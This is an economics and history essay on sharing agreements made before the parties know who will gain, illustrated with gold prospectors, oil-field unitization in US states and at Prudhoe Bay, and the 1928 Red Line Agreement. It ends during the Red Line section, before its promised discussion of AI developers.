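# Sharing agreements made before anyone knew who would strike it rich: the precedents and what they suggest for AI

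## Why shares are easier to agree before anyone knows who will gain

On 5 February 1869 two Cornish miners, John Deason and Richard Oates, unearthed the largest alluvial gold nugget ever found, at Moliagul in Victoria, Australia. It lay about three centimetres below the surface and had a net weight of 72 kilograms. Suppose that two miners like them had held neighbouring claims and dug alone. The evening before the find, when gold was as likely on one claim as on the other, they could have agreed to split whatever turned up. A day later, agreement would have been much harder to reach, because the miner with the gold would have gained nothing by offering half.

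An ex ante agreement is an agreement on shares made before the parties know who will gain. The winner is the party that turns out to hold most of the gain the agreement covers. Prospectors, oil companies, inventors, states and foragers have all made such agreements. The idea has come up again for companies that build advanced AI, because nobody knows which of them, if any, will end up with most of the money.

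Once signed, an agreement has four possible outcomes. It counts as honoured if the winner pays as written, and as renegotiated if the parties bargain again and change the shares. It counts as evaded if the winner escapes the payment, for instance by hiding the find or taking the gain in a form the text does not cover. It remains untested if no gain ever arrives to trigger it. An untested agreement is easy to misread, since it can stay in force for decades and still give no evidence of what a winner would do.

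### Insurance, and rules that nobody can rig

The simplest reason to sign early is insurance. A risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average, and economists represent this with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as income grows, such as the square root. Suppose exactly one of the two prospectors' claims holds gold worth 100, and each prospector has a one-half chance of owning it. Alone, a prospector has an even chance of utility 10 (the square root of 100) or 0, so his expected utility is 5. If they agree to split the gold equally, each receives 50 whatever happens, which gives a utility of about 7.07. The total amount of gold is the same, so the improvement comes entirely from risk pooling, which means combining uncertain gains so that each party's income varies less.

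The same numbers show why agreement is easier to reach on the first evening. A sure 25 gives each prospector a utility of 5, the same as digging alone, so before the find each would sign for any share above 25. Every split between 25–75 and 75–25 leaves both better off, and half each is the obvious choice. After the find, the winner needs the full 100 to do as well as he would by walking away, so no split is left that both would accept.

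The other reason is fairness. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), argues that people who will later quarrel over particular decisions can still agree on the rules for making them. A person choosing a rule cannot predict whether he will be on the winning or the losing side of those decisions, so self-interest, without any generosity, leads him to a rule that suits the average member. The chapter compares this with players settling the rules of a game before play starts. Economists call this inability to predict one's own role a veil of uncertainty.

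Buchanan and Tullock also list what a person would need to rig a rule in his own favour. He would have to foresee which issues will arise and how an even-handed rule would settle them, find another rule that does better for him on those issues without bringing him greater losses elsewhere, and get everybody else to accept it. A prospector who knows nothing about either claim cannot make those forecasts. Rigging is also harder when the rule covers every find for ten years rather than a single hole.

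Two better-known thought experiments use ignorance in a similar way. William Vickrey in 1945 and John Harsanyi in 1953 each imagined an observer who compares income distributions, knowing every income in them and having an equal chance of landing in each position. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, objected that not knowing where you will land does not imply that every position is equally likely. John Rawls's veil of ignorance hides more, since his parties choose principles of justice without knowing any of their personal characteristics or circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls meant this contract as a hypothetical device for working out what justice requires, and it creates no new duties. Prospectors, by contrast, know a good deal about themselves and their ground, and they make a real promise that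 one of them could break.

Real parties seldom have equal odds, and Buchanan and Tullock accepted that their argument fails for a group that already expects to dominate, because it has no economic motive to accept equal rules. The prospectors' example shows roughly how much foreknowledge removes that motive. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of holding the gold has an expected utility of 6 without a deal, so he still gains by accepting half. He no longer gains once his chance passes about 71 per cent. At 80 per cent he will want at least 64 of the 100, while his neighbour, with a 20 per cent chance, would take anything above 4. They can still agree on a split, but not an equal one. Oil leaseholders are in roughly this position when they bargain after drilling.

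Not knowing who will gain does not eliminate all haggling, either. When everyone must consent, each person can withhold something the others need, and Buchanan and Tullock expected stubborn bargainers to be rewarded. A party that refuses to join, or delays joining, to get a larger share is called a holdout. The problem is small with two prospectors but grows quickly with the number of signatures required.

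### News that comes too early

Information can make insurance impossible if it reveals who will gain before people have agreed to share. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed this with an example in which people own claims to corn, each of which pays out in only one of two possible future states of the world. If an announcement reveals the true state before anyone has traded, people who happen to hold the right claims become rich and the others become poor. Trade can no longer even out the difference, because nobody gives up good claims for worthless ones. Hirshleifer concluded that a risk-averse community would "actually pay something to a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal" the state before trading opens. He called the added hazard distributive risk, to distinguish it from the underlying risk about which state will occur. Later economists named the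 result the Hirshleifer effect.

Suppose a surveyor can tell which claim holds the gold. If she tells the prospectors before they sign the agreement, each has an even chance of 100 or nothing instead of a sure 50, and his expected utility drops from 7.07 to 5. Before she speaks, each would therefore give up as much as half of his 50 to keep her quiet until they have signed. If she speaks after they sign, the news leaves them no worse off, provided that they keep the agreement.

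In Hirshleifer's corn example, the news cannot change what anyone produces. He noted that when news can change production, it has a value of its own, which must be weighed against the lost insurance. This qualification matters for anything people have to work for. For example, a survey that saves one prospector a year of digging in barren rock may well be worth having early.

He also saw that people can behave as if they already knew the outcome. When beliefs differ, he wrote, "every person may be better informed, in his own opinion". If both prospectors are 80 per cent sure that the gold is on their own side of the fence, each wants at least 64 out of 100, and no split will satisfy them both. They can no longer insure each other, even though the surveyor hasn't reported anything. In this example that happens whenever both put their own chances above about 71 per cent, so not knowing who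 will gain helps people agree only if they accept that they don't know.

Private knowledge causes a different problem. A prospector who has secretly found that his own claim is barren will gladly sign an agreement that gives him half of what his neighbour finds, and a neighbour who suspects this will be wary of the deal.

### Why keeping the agreement is harder than signing it

If one of the two who signed for half each strikes gold, paying his partner leaves him with 50 and a utility of 7.07, while keeping all 100 gives him a utility of 10. The agreement was valuable to him as insurance before the draw, but he now knows he doesn't need it. If the draw happens only once, he has no future sharing to lose, so a purely self-interested winner, however patient, keeps the gold unless something outside the agreement makes him pay.

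Repetition can change this, and economists studying limited commitment have worked out when. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, modelled two self-interested households with separate, uncertain incomes and no court to enforce a promise between them, and looked for the best sharing arrangement that repeated dealing alone could support. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, gave an exact condition for full sharing. In his model, two people receive a fresh random income each round, their combined income never changes, and either may refuse to pay. Without outside help, the worst penalty is a permanent end to sharing, which leaves each person with only their own income.

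Write β for the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person puts on the next round relative to the present one. The prospectors now face a new draw every round, independent of the last. For the winner to prefer paying, it must be true that

7.07 / (1 − β) ≥ 10 + 5β / (1 − β)

The left side is the value of a half share now and in every later round, and the right side is the value of keeping all 100 today and then digging alone, with expected utility 5 in each later round. Multiplying through by (1 − β) gives 7.07 ≥ 10 − 5β, so β must be at least about 0.59. Above that figure the half-share bargain is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it even when no court or outside power compels them to. Kocherlakota used the same utility function and even odds to show that full sharing can fail. When β is 0.5, keeping the bargain is worth 14.14 and breaking it is worth 15.

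The weight reflects both patience and the chance that there will be another round. For two people who care about the future as much as the present, a weight of 0.59 means a 59 per cent chance, after each draw, that another follows, or about 1.4 further rounds on average. Hunters, whose luck can change from one day to the next, should easily exceed that.

Deterrence here depends heavily on exclusion being permanent. A winner who defects gains 2.93 at once (10 less 7.07), then loses 2.07 (7.07 less 5) in each round he is shut out of sharing. Shutting him out for one round would therefore never deter him, however patient he is. Two rounds would deter him only if he gave the next round a weight of about 0.79 or more.

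A weight below 0.59 rules out equal shares, but smaller payments are still possible. If the winner pays the same amount each time, the most he will willingly pay depends on the weight as follows.

| Weight on the next round | Most the winner will pay, out of 100 | Expected utility of each party per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5.98 |
| 0.4 | 22 | 6.76 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 7.00 |
| 0.59 or more | 50 | 7.07 |

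At a weight of 0.5, the winner keeps 64 and pays 36, and the pair still gets nearly all the benefit of full insurance. An agreement to pay 36 is worth far more to them than an agreement to pay 50, because the winner will actually pay 36.

Payments can also depend on the past. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (1997), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, studied two households that each run a 10 per cent risk of losing half their income in any period. When full sharing is not possible, their best arrangement is rather like a loan with forgiveness. A household that suffers a loss receives help, then pays some of it back in each ordinary period until either household suffers the next loss, when the old debt lapses and a new one begins. The luckier household gives more than it otherwise would because it can expect some repayment.

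Ligon and colleagues then compared these predictions with income and consumption records from three villages in southern India between 1975 and 1984. In all three, models in which households may renege fitted the data better than a model of full insurance. The version with repayments fitted better than the simpler Coate and Ravallion version in two villages, though in one of those it required assuming that households gave implausibly little weight to the future. It also predicted more sharing than actually took place. Barr (2003), in *Risk Pooling, Commitment and Information*, also concluded from earlier empirical studies that full risk pooling is rare.

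Some of the gap may come from assumptions that make sharing easier in theory than in practice. In Kocherlakota's model, everyone sees what everyone else has received, so nobody can hide a find. Income also cannot be saved, so a winner cannot live off this year's luck after his partner stops sharing. Gold can be saved, so a prospector who can bury half of his 100 for a bad year has less to fear from exclusion and will need a weight above 0.59 before he pays.

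The alternative is outside enforcement, which is the only option when there is a single draw. Ligon and colleagues allowed for it by adding a direct penalty for breach, such as social stigma, to the loss of future sharing. If the penalty is large enough, full insurance is possible however little the parties care about the future. In the prospectors' case, a court that always finds the gold only has to hand over the 50 that the winner owes. If the court catches a defaulter only half the time, it has to take about 83 of his 100 when it does catch him, or he will be better off defaulting.

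### Not knowing who, and not knowing how much

The examples so far fix the prize at 100 and leave open only who gets it. In most real ventures the size of the prize is uncertain too, and sharing protects only against the uncertainty about who gets it. Suppose the hill holds either 200 or nothing, with even odds, and any gold is equally likely to lie on either claim. A prospector alone has a one-quarter chance of 200, for an expected utility of 3.54. Pooling gives him a one-half chance of 100, which raises it to 5. This is still below the 7.07 of the earlier example, because two people cannot insure each other against an empty hill. Ligon and colleagues make the same distinction for a village, where neighbours can help a household struck by illness, but a drought hits every household at once.

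If everyone knows who will win and only the size of the gain is in doubt, the veil of uncertainty is gone. A prospector who owns the only promising claim gets no insurance from a neighbour with no prospects to pool. The neighbour has to offer something else for a share, such as money or supplies.

Parties can sign an agreement without knowing how large a find will be, because they can agree on percentages. With square-root utility, each party would accept the same percentages for a small find as for a large one. But a very large find can make the finder unwilling to pay. Suppose the prospectors expect finds of about 100 a round and one of them hits a windfall, a gain far larger than a party could ordinarily expect, worth 10,000. Handing over half now lowers his utility by 29.3, while each later round of sharing is still worth only 2.07 to him. He will pay only if his weight on the next round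 is at least 0.93, which corresponds to about fourteen further rounds on average, compared with 1.4 for a find of 100.

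## Oil and gas fields run as one unit

Unlike the gold in the prospectors' hill, oil and gas move underground. When a well lowers the pressure in part of a reservoir, oil flows towards it, including from under other people's land. In the United States the owner of the surface usually holds the mineral rights too, so a single reservoir can lie beneath dozens of properties leased to different companies. Under American law's rule of capture, the oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface.

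A company that leaves its oil in the ground may therefore lose it to a neighbour, so every leaseholder has a reason to drill many wells and pump them fast. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, describe a one-acre lot in Kilgore, Texas, with 27 producing wells. They also cite an estimate by the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, that unnecessary wells in the East Texas field alone had cost more than $200 million by 1937.

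The race to drill also leaves oil in the ground. In many reservoirs the oil holds dissolved natural gas, and the pressure of that gas drives the oil to the surface. Fast pumping lets the gas come out of solution and escape first, because it is lighter. The remaining oil is thicker and harder to move, and some of it stays trapped permanently. In the Kelly-Snyder field in Texas, underground pressure fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1952. According to a 1940s trade journal estimate, early coordination could recover two to five times as much oil from such fields as unrestrained pumping.

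Unitization means running an oil or gas field as one operation, with costs and revenue divided among the leaseholders by formula. The leaseholders put one company, the unit operator, in charge. It places wells where they add most to the field's total output, plugs many of the others, and uses some to push water or gas back into the rock. Leaseholders paid by formula gain nothing by draining the lease next door, so they stop racing to pump first.

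The prospectors' agreement only spread risk, but a unit can also increase the total earned from the field. An oil company that doesn't mind risk can therefore still earn more from a smaller share of a better-run field. Even so, Libecap and Wiggins found that units were common only on federal land, where companies could agree to form one before they drilled.

### Signing before anyone drills

An exploratory unit is formed before drilling has shown where the oil or gas lies. Congress provided for units on federal land in 1930, after competitive pumping at Kettleman Hills in California had begun to reduce the government's royalties.

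Libecap and Wiggins describe the usual procedure. Companies identify a promising rock formation and combine the leases above it into a unit, generally within six months and by majority vote. The federal Bureau of Land Management approves and monitors the plan. The companies divide the costs and returns of prospecting according to the acreage each has leased, since nobody yet has a better measure of what a lease is worth. The operator must drill throughout the unit rather than concentrate on its own leases.

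The law also rewards companies for joining a unit. It normally limits a company to 246,080 leased acres in one state, but acreage inside a unit does not count towards the limit. Leases that would otherwise run for up to 20 years last as long as the unit does.

When a well finds oil in commercial quantities, the Bureau marks off the proven ground as a participating area. Leases inside the area share the revenue by acreage, and those outside receive nothing until drilling proves their ground too. The area can grow or shrink as new wells come in. A company that thinks the operator is neglecting its lease can drill there itself. If it finds recoverable oil, it can demand that the lease be added to the participating area and that it be paid several times its drilling costs.

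The participating area greatly weakens this precedent. Suppose four companies hold leases of equal size. One lease has oil worth 80 beneath it, another has oil worth 20, and the other two have none. If the companies had agreed to pool everything, each would receive 25. In an exploratory unit, only the two companies on proven ground share the oil, so they receive 50 each and the others get nothing.

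The square-root utility function from the prospectors' example shows how much insurance this provides. Before drilling, when each company is equally likely to hold any of the four leases, its expected utility is 3.35 if everyone keeps the oil under their own land. The exploratory unit raises that to 3.54, and full pooling would raise it to 5. With these numbers the unit delivers about a ninth of the insurance that was available. (The example leaves out the additional oil that joint operation saves, which is probably the greater attraction.)

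According to Libecap and Wiggins, the restriction protects companies whose leases might turn out to be rich by limiting how much they can lose to owners of poor ground. Exploratory units are therefore good evidence that companies will agree on a formula before they know whom it favours, but they provide little evidence about whether a winner would pay a company that found nothing.

### What drilling reveals, and to whom

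Before drilling, the leases on a formation look much alike, and no company can tell whether a simple formula will work for or against it. Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty describes this situation fairly well. The first successful well starts to reduce the uncertainty, but unevenly, because it gives information only about the rock close to it and the company that drilled it learns the most.

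From then on, the value of a lease depends on quantities that engineers have to estimate from a few wells: how thick the oil-bearing rock is between them, how easily oil flows through it, and how much oil will drift in from elsewhere. During negotiations over the Prentice field in West Texas, the companies' estimates of porosity (the share of the rock that is open space, where oil can collect) differed by 60 to 100 per cent. Such disagreements helped delay a unit there for nine years. Each company also has production records that bear on what its leases are worth, but the others can't easily check them and have good reason not to trust them.

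Libecap and Wiggins argue that this private knowledge is the main reason negotiations fail. A company will happily sign if its lease looks worse in its own data than in the public estimate. If the lease looks better, the company may wait for more production figures to support its case, provided it expects to gain more from a larger share than it loses while the field deteriorates.

Suppose a field is worth 100 if the companies unitize now but 90 if they wait two years. A small company with one lease is offered 5 per cent and privately expects that later data will justify 6. It gets 5 by signing now and 5.4 by waiting, so it waits. A large company with ten leases is offered 50 per cent. If the offer undervalues one of its leases by the same amount and values the other nine correctly, waiting would bring it 51 per cent of 90, or 45.9, so it signs now for 50. This example ignores what each company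 pumps in the meantime, but it shows why Libecap and Wiggins expected holdouts to be small companies with a few very productive leases.

Paying such a company extra to join is difficult because the offer gives every company a reason to say that its private data are excellent.

The dispute fades as the field empties, because more wells and a longer production history bring the estimates closer together and there is less future oil to argue about. But by then a unit can no longer prevent most of the damage. Wiggins and Libecap (1985) studied seven of these late negotiations in *Oil field unitization*. The negotiations took between four and nine years, and five ended in units that covered only part of the field.

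Companies that run only part of a field as a unit still have to keep their oil from flowing to neighbouring areas. On the Slaughter field in West Texas, efforts to form a single unit failed, and companies ended up with 28 separate operating areas. They drilled 427 water injection wells that production itself didn't require, at about $360,000 each, to stop oil from migrating across the boundaries.

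Real oil fields differ in so many ways that the effect of information is hard to isolate. Wiggins, Hackett and Battalio (1991), in *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, ran a laboratory bargaining experiment modelled on unit negotiations. They concluded that their results fitted problems that the economist Alvin Roth and his co-authors had identified in earlier experiments. In one of Roth's designs, pairs of players divided lottery tickets that gave each player a chance at a prize of a different size. Players who knew only their own prize tended to split the tickets equally, whereas players who knew both prizes moved towards equal expected winnings. Knowing both prizes gave them a second standard of fairness to argue about. Well data may do the same for oil companies, since a company with a rich lease can then argue for shares based on productivity instead of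 acreage.

The Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission (IOGCC), an organisation of oil-producing states, considers it an advantage that engineers usually know a field's boundaries and geology well by the time a unit is formed. In its view, this allows a more equitable division of revenue than was possible when the field was new. Whether late information helps depends on the purpose of the shares. More data are better for giving each owner the value of the oil beneath their land. But a rough formula works better for getting everyone to sign while there is still a great deal to save, because nobody can yet tell whom it favours.

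### Wyoming, Oklahoma and Texas

Libecap and Wiggins compared three states between 1948 and 1975 to see whether early signing mattered on a larger scale. Most land in Wyoming is federal, so companies there could form exploratory units. Oklahoma and Texas permitted units only on developed ground. Oklahoma let a large enough majority force the other operators to join, while Texas required everyone to agree.

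| State | When a unit could form | Approval needed | Output from fieldwide units, 1948 | Output from fieldwide units, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (federal land) | Before drilling | Majority | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After development | 63% of operators, weighted by acreage (85% until 1951) | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | After development | Unanimous | 0% | 20% |

Their theory predicts this ranking, but the zero for Texas in 1948 is not evidence of the effect of unanimity, because state antitrust law effectively prohibited units there until 1949.

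Depleted fields are easier to unitize and large ones are harder, so Libecap and Wiggins also ran a regression that controlled for depletion and field size. It estimated Wyoming at 59 percentage points above Texas in 1975, close to the raw gap of 62. The estimate for Oklahoma was less stable, at 14 points above Texas in 1975 and 37 points above at the average values for the whole period. With only three states, though, the regression cannot separate the effect of federal policy from the effects of Wyoming's other permanent differences.

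A single landlord collected royalties across each federal field, so it stood to gain if the field was run well. It issued large leases, of up to 2,560 acres for prospecting, so fewer companies had to agree. On the Oklahoma City field in 1930, by contrast, about 85 leases covered less than 50 acres each. The exemption from the acreage limit gave companies on federal land another reason to join. Any of these differences could have raised Wyoming's figures even if ignorance had no effect.

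The best reply comes from older federal fields, which companies had developed before trying to unitize them. They had the same landlord and the same acreage exemption, yet Libecap and Wiggins report that negotiations there were slow and often broke down, as they did in Oklahoma and Texas. Salt Creek, the largest field in Wyoming, was discovered in 1917 but not unitized until 1939. This comparison is better evidence that timing matters than the one between states, but it also has weaknesses. The federal unit provisions date only from 1930, so bargaining cannot explain the entire delay at Salt Creek. Libecap and Wiggins also do not say how many of the negotiations on older fields failed.

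Compulsion clearly mattered too. In a random sample of 261 unitized fields in Oklahoma, 134 had gone ahead with less than full approval, at levels from 67 to 99 per cent. In Texas, where one refusal could block a fieldwide unit, the regulator often approved smaller units that left out the companies that refused. But Oklahoma could compel holdouts and still reached only 38 per cent, so compulsion alone does not explain Wyoming's 82. Most oil states have since accepted some form of compulsion. The IOGCC's list for June 2000 shows approval thresholds mostly between 60 and 80 per cent, with Texas the only major producer that had no compulsory law.

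The rules came out of a political fight in which some parties already knew whether they would gain or lose. Libecap and Wiggins showed in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (1984) that Oklahoma and Texas designed their output quotas in the 1930s to favour small firms. East Texas based its quotas on the number of wells, which rewarded companies that drilled many wells on a small lease. Such a company could tell, without knowing any geology, that it would lose from shares based on acreage. Uncertainty about where the oil lies is therefore not enough to produce early agreement if the existing rules already favour some firms.

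Small producers in Texas defeated every attempt to pass a law making units compulsory for the 26 years after 1949. In Oklahoma they were weaker and could not stop such a law, but they got it limited to fully developed fields, which in effect let them find out what they had before anyone could make them share it.

A later study complicates this account. In *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization Legislation*, MacDonald compared fields in Texas and Oklahoma using production lists from 1999. The gap between the two states had persisted, with units in 91 per cent of Oklahoma's large fields and 46 per cent of those in Texas. But ownership was more fragmented in Oklahoma, where large fields averaged 132 leases and 37 operators, against 78 leases and 19 operators in Texas. In random samples of about 300 fields from each state, a single operator controlled the whole field in 65 per cent of the Texas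 cases and 18 per cent of the Oklahoma ones.

MacDonald suggests that Oklahoma adopted a stronger law partly because it had a bigger problem. If so, a low rate of unitization in Texas makes waste there look worse than it is, since a company that controls an entire field doesn't need a contract to run it as one unit. The evidence is indirect, because ownership in 1999 may differ considerably from ownership in 1945, when Oklahoma passed its law. It also compares only Oklahoma and Texas, and doesn't explain Wyoming's lead over both.

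### Why costs and revenue need the same formula

Once companies have signed, they have to run the field together, possibly for 20 years or more. No contract can anticipate every change in prices, technology or the behaviour of the reservoir. *The Self-Enforcing Provisions of Oil and Gas Unit Operating Agreements* (Smith and Libecap, 1999) argues that the partners will still cooperate if each company's share of revenue equals its share of costs.

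Suppose an owner receives a share r of revenue and pays a share c of costs. It gains from an investment that costs C and brings in R whenever

rR > cC, or equivalently R/C > c/r

If r and c are equal, this reduces to R > C, which is also the test for whether the investment is worthwhile for the field. Owners with 2 per cent and 60 per cent will then vote the same way if they agree about the facts.

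This agreement breaks down when a company's share of revenue differs from its share of costs. If one company receives 40 per cent of the revenue but pays only 20 per cent of the cost of injection wells, it will favour any well that returns more than $0.50 per dollar spent. Its partner, with 60 per cent of the revenue and 80 per cent of the cost, will oppose any well that returns less than $1.33. They will disagree about every well in between, even if their engineers forecast the returns accurately.

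When each owner's share of the costs equals its share of the revenue, the owners can leave most decisions to the operator. The operator is usually the company with the largest holding, so it loses most from bad management, and the other owners supervise it through votes weighted by their shares. New information about the reservoir or the price of oil changes what all the owners want in the same direction, so they don't have to renegotiate the shares.

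Smith and Libecap examined 60 unit contracts from the United States and Canada, signed between 1934 and 1992, with two to 113 owners each. They checked whether each owner's share of costs equaled its share of production at any given time.

| Type of unit | Contracts | Equal cost and production shares |
|---|---|---|
| One set of shares throughout | 27 | 27 |
| Different shares in successive phases of production | 19 | 19 |
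| Separate shares for oil and gas areas | 11 | 1 |
| Both phases and separate areas | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 47 |

In units with successive phases, natural pressure brings up the oil in the primary phase, and the operator injects water or gas to push out more in the secondary phase. A lease that does well in one phase can do poorly in the other, so an owner could try to hasten or delay the next phase. Nearly all contracts for these units fix in advance the event that starts the next phase, such as a certain ratio of gas to oil in the output. This tends to prevent manipulation, because an owner with a larger share of the secondary phase who holds back primary production only delays the depletion that would start that phase.

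Smith and Libecap searched court cases and regulators' records and found little sign of prolonged conflict among the Texas and Oklahoma units in their sample. They also report that owners rarely threatened to pull out to force better terms. This suggests that most of these agreements were honoured, but the evidence is not strong, because partners usually settle disputes through private mediation, which leaves no public record. The one field in the sample with a long public record of disputes had separate shares for oil and gas.

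### Prudhoe Bay

Oil companies discovered the Prudhoe Bay field, on the north coast of Alaska, in early 1968. It contained a large body of oil with a cap of natural gas above it. BP's leases lay mostly over the oil (the "oil rim"), while those of Exxon and ARCO (the Atlantic Richfield Company) were concentrated over the gas cap. The companies began negotiating over a unit in 1969, when they already knew from the discovery what they had to bargain with.

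The companies could not agree on what the gas was worth. There was no pipeline to take it to market from the remote field. If nobody ever sold it, its main use would be to maintain the pressure that helped the oil out of the ground. The companies could not find a formula that would give each of them a single share of everything the field produced. In 1977, after eight years of bargaining, they settled on a separate set of shares for each part of the field.

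| Company | Share of the oil rim | Share of the gas cap |
|---|---|---|
| BP | 51% | 14% |
| Exxon | 22% | 42% |
| ARCO | 22% | 42% |
| Small holders | 5% | 2% |

Owners split costs in the same percentages as production within each part of the field, but not across the field as a whole, and measures that increased oil production often reduced gas sales. Suppose putting gas back into the reservoir would bring up extra oil worth 150 but lose 100 in gas sales. The field gains 50. If the oil-rim owners receive the benefit and the gas-cap owners bear the cost, BP gains 62.5 (51 per cent of 150, less 14 per cent of 100), while Exxon and ARCO lose 9 each. Now suppose the extra oil is worth only 100 and the lost sales come to 200. The field loses 100, but BP still gains 23. Under a single set of shares, all the owners would have supported the first plan and rejected the second.

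The real dispute was over natural gas liquids, which are heavier components of the gas that can travel down an oil pipeline mixed with crude. ARCO and Exxon wanted to extract and sell as much of these liquids as the Trans-Alaska Pipeline could carry. BP wanted to turn the gas into a fluid that could be injected to help recover more of the remaining oil.

On 9 February 1995 ARCO, which operated facilities in the eastern half of the field, increased its shipments of liquids without BP's consent. BP, which operated the western half, cut its own shipments by enough to leave the total unchanged. ARCO responded by blending in more liquids, and BP offset that too. BP then went to the Alaska Superior Court for the right to take physical possession of its share of production, so that ARCO could not use BP's oil to carry its own liquids. BP also asked the state's utilities commission for permission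 to build a second pipeline within the field to keep its oil separate. Smith and Libecap point out that the field did not need this pipeline, whose only purpose was to protect BP against its partners.

BP said that injecting as much gas as possible would add 150 to 200 million barrels to the field's total output, and that ARCO's plan would forfeit 60 to 80 million of them. BP had an obvious interest in a high figure, and the other companies disputed the size of the loss. For comparison, Smith and Libecap note that the industry counts any American reservoir with 100 million recoverable barrels as a giant. They attribute the start of the field's decline in 1988 to another disagreement, over who would pay for equipment to handle the growing volume of gas that came up with the oil.

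The companies at Prudhoe Bay renegotiated their agreement repeatedly, making at least seven significant amendments in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly over the valuation of oil and gas and over investment. Arbitrators, courts or state agencies sometimes had to force the changes. The unit survived, perhaps because breaking it up would have been much worse.

The split shares may not have been the only cause. MacDonald reports that neither BP nor ARCO would give up the prestige of operating North America's largest oil field, so each ran part of it, which made the field less efficient. With a single operator, the 1995 dispute over shipments could hardly have taken the form it did. But BP and its partners would still have had opposing interests in the gas, whoever ran the field.

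Forcing the companies into a single set of shares might not have solved the problem. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, show that when a field contains substances as different as oil and gas, there may be no plan for a full unit that leaves every party at least as well off as some looser arrangement. A regulator who compels a full unit would then harm at least one of them. Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, go further and argue that unit contracts with enough gaps may be no better than competitive pumping. A badly designed unit can replace the problem of too many companies taking oil with that of too many being able to block a decision. Both results are theoretical and don't establish how often these problems occur, but they help explain why companies sometimes stay out of units that look profitable on paper.

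### Recalculating the shares

A formula agreed on early rests on poor information and may later prove badly wrong. A redetermination clause lets the owners recalculate their shares at set times or after set events, using data from later wells. Such clauses are common in agreements for North Sea fields. Unlike the amendments at Prudhoe Bay, a redetermination follows a procedure the parties accepted at the start, so changing the shares can count as honouring the agreement.

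In the units Libecap and Wiggins studied in Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming between 1948 and 1975, companies fixed their shares permanently. A unit's operator changes how oil moves through the reservoir by closing some wells and injecting water or gas through others. After a few years nobody can tell which lease a given barrel came from, or which lease would have produced it without the unit, so production records can't be used to revise the shares. A redetermination typically relies instead on a new estimate of how much oil originally lay beneath each lease.

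The participating areas on federal land allow limited adjustment. A lease can enter or leave as new wells are drilled, but the rule that leases share by acreage stays the same. The Bureau only has to decide whether a piece of ground is productive, which is much easier than determining how productive it is.

A company may be more willing to sign early if it knows it can correct a bad guess later. But the correction reopens the dispute that early signing was supposed to avoid, at a time when every owner has its own wells and engineers. In a field of 500 million barrels, one percentage point of an owner's share is 5 million barrels, and whatever one owner gains the others lose. Each can therefore justify spending heavily on studies that favour its side, even though they produce no more oil.

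Redetermination also takes away the insurance that pooling provides against a poor lease. If the four companies in the earlier example pooled everything equally and later recalculated their shares with perfect accuracy, they would end up with 80, 20, nothing and nothing, as if each had kept its own oil. They would still benefit from running the field together.

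## The 1928 Red Line Agreement among oil companies

On 31 July 1928 a group of British, Dutch, French and American oil companies signed an agreement that covered most of the former Ottoman Empire, including Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Qatar, whereas a unit covers a single field. They promised to seek oil there only together and in fixed proportions, through their jointly owned Turkish Petroleum Company, which was renamed the Iraq Petroleum Company (IPC) in 1929. Calouste Gulbenkian, the businessman who had founded the company in 1912, later said he had drawn the area's boundary in red on a map.

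Four groups held 23.75 per cent each: the Anglo-Persian Oil Company (now BP), Royal Dutch-Shell, the Compagnie Française des Pétroles (CFP, now Total) and a consortium of five American companies. Gulbenkian held the other 5 per cent. By 1934 only two of the American companies remained, Standard Oil of New Jersey ("Jersey Standard") and Socony-Vacuum ("Socony"), which together later became ExxonMobil. Anglo-Persian had given up half its stake when the shares were redivided, and GEO ExPro's *Once Upon a Red Line* reports that the company received a 10 per cent royalty in compensation.

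The partners' promise to act only together, known as the self-denying clause, predated the 1928 agreement. An agreement of 19 March 1914, preserved in the British Library's *File 3877/1912 Pt 5 ‘Turkey in Asia’*, barred them from any direct or indirect stake in producing crude oil on Ottoman territory except through the company. It exempted Egypt, Kuwait and a strip along the Persian border. The 1928 agreement also left out Egypt and Kuwait. According to Conlin (2018), in *From the Jaws of Defeat*, French negotiators made sure it covered places the Ottomans had barely ruled.

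Unlike the prospectors in the earlier example, who searched separately and promised to split whatever they found, the oil companies promised not to search separately. A partner that wanted a concession (a government's permission to explore and produce in its territory) had to bring it to the group, and all the partners would then share the costs and the oil. If every partner obeyed, none would hold a find alone, so none would have to be persuaded to give up part of one.

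### What the partners knew when they signed

Iraq was no longer a gamble by July 1928. The company had started drilling on 5 April 1927, and a government answer in Hansard (1927), the record of the British Parliament, shows that it had found nothing worth producing by mid-May. That October it struck a gusher near Kirkuk. In January 1928 the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, announced the coming agreement and described the well. The Press Association's *Agreement with France* gave an expert estimate of 3.6 million tons a year, enough for France's share of this one well to cover almost half of the country's oil imports. (The output Briand reported, 3,600 tons in three days, works out at about an eighth of that.)

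Country Studies, a reference work on Iraq, says that the discovery hastened the negotiations. The Americans had already been discussing a stake for years. According to State Department cables from December 1924, the other groups were urging them to agree to take shares even before Iraq had granted the concession, but the Americans thought this was unsafe.

The partners knew much less about the countries outside Iraq. Nobody had yet found oil in Bahrain, Saudi Arabia or Qatar, and nobody knew which company would get the right to look for it, so the self-denying clause was a true ex ante agreement for those countries.

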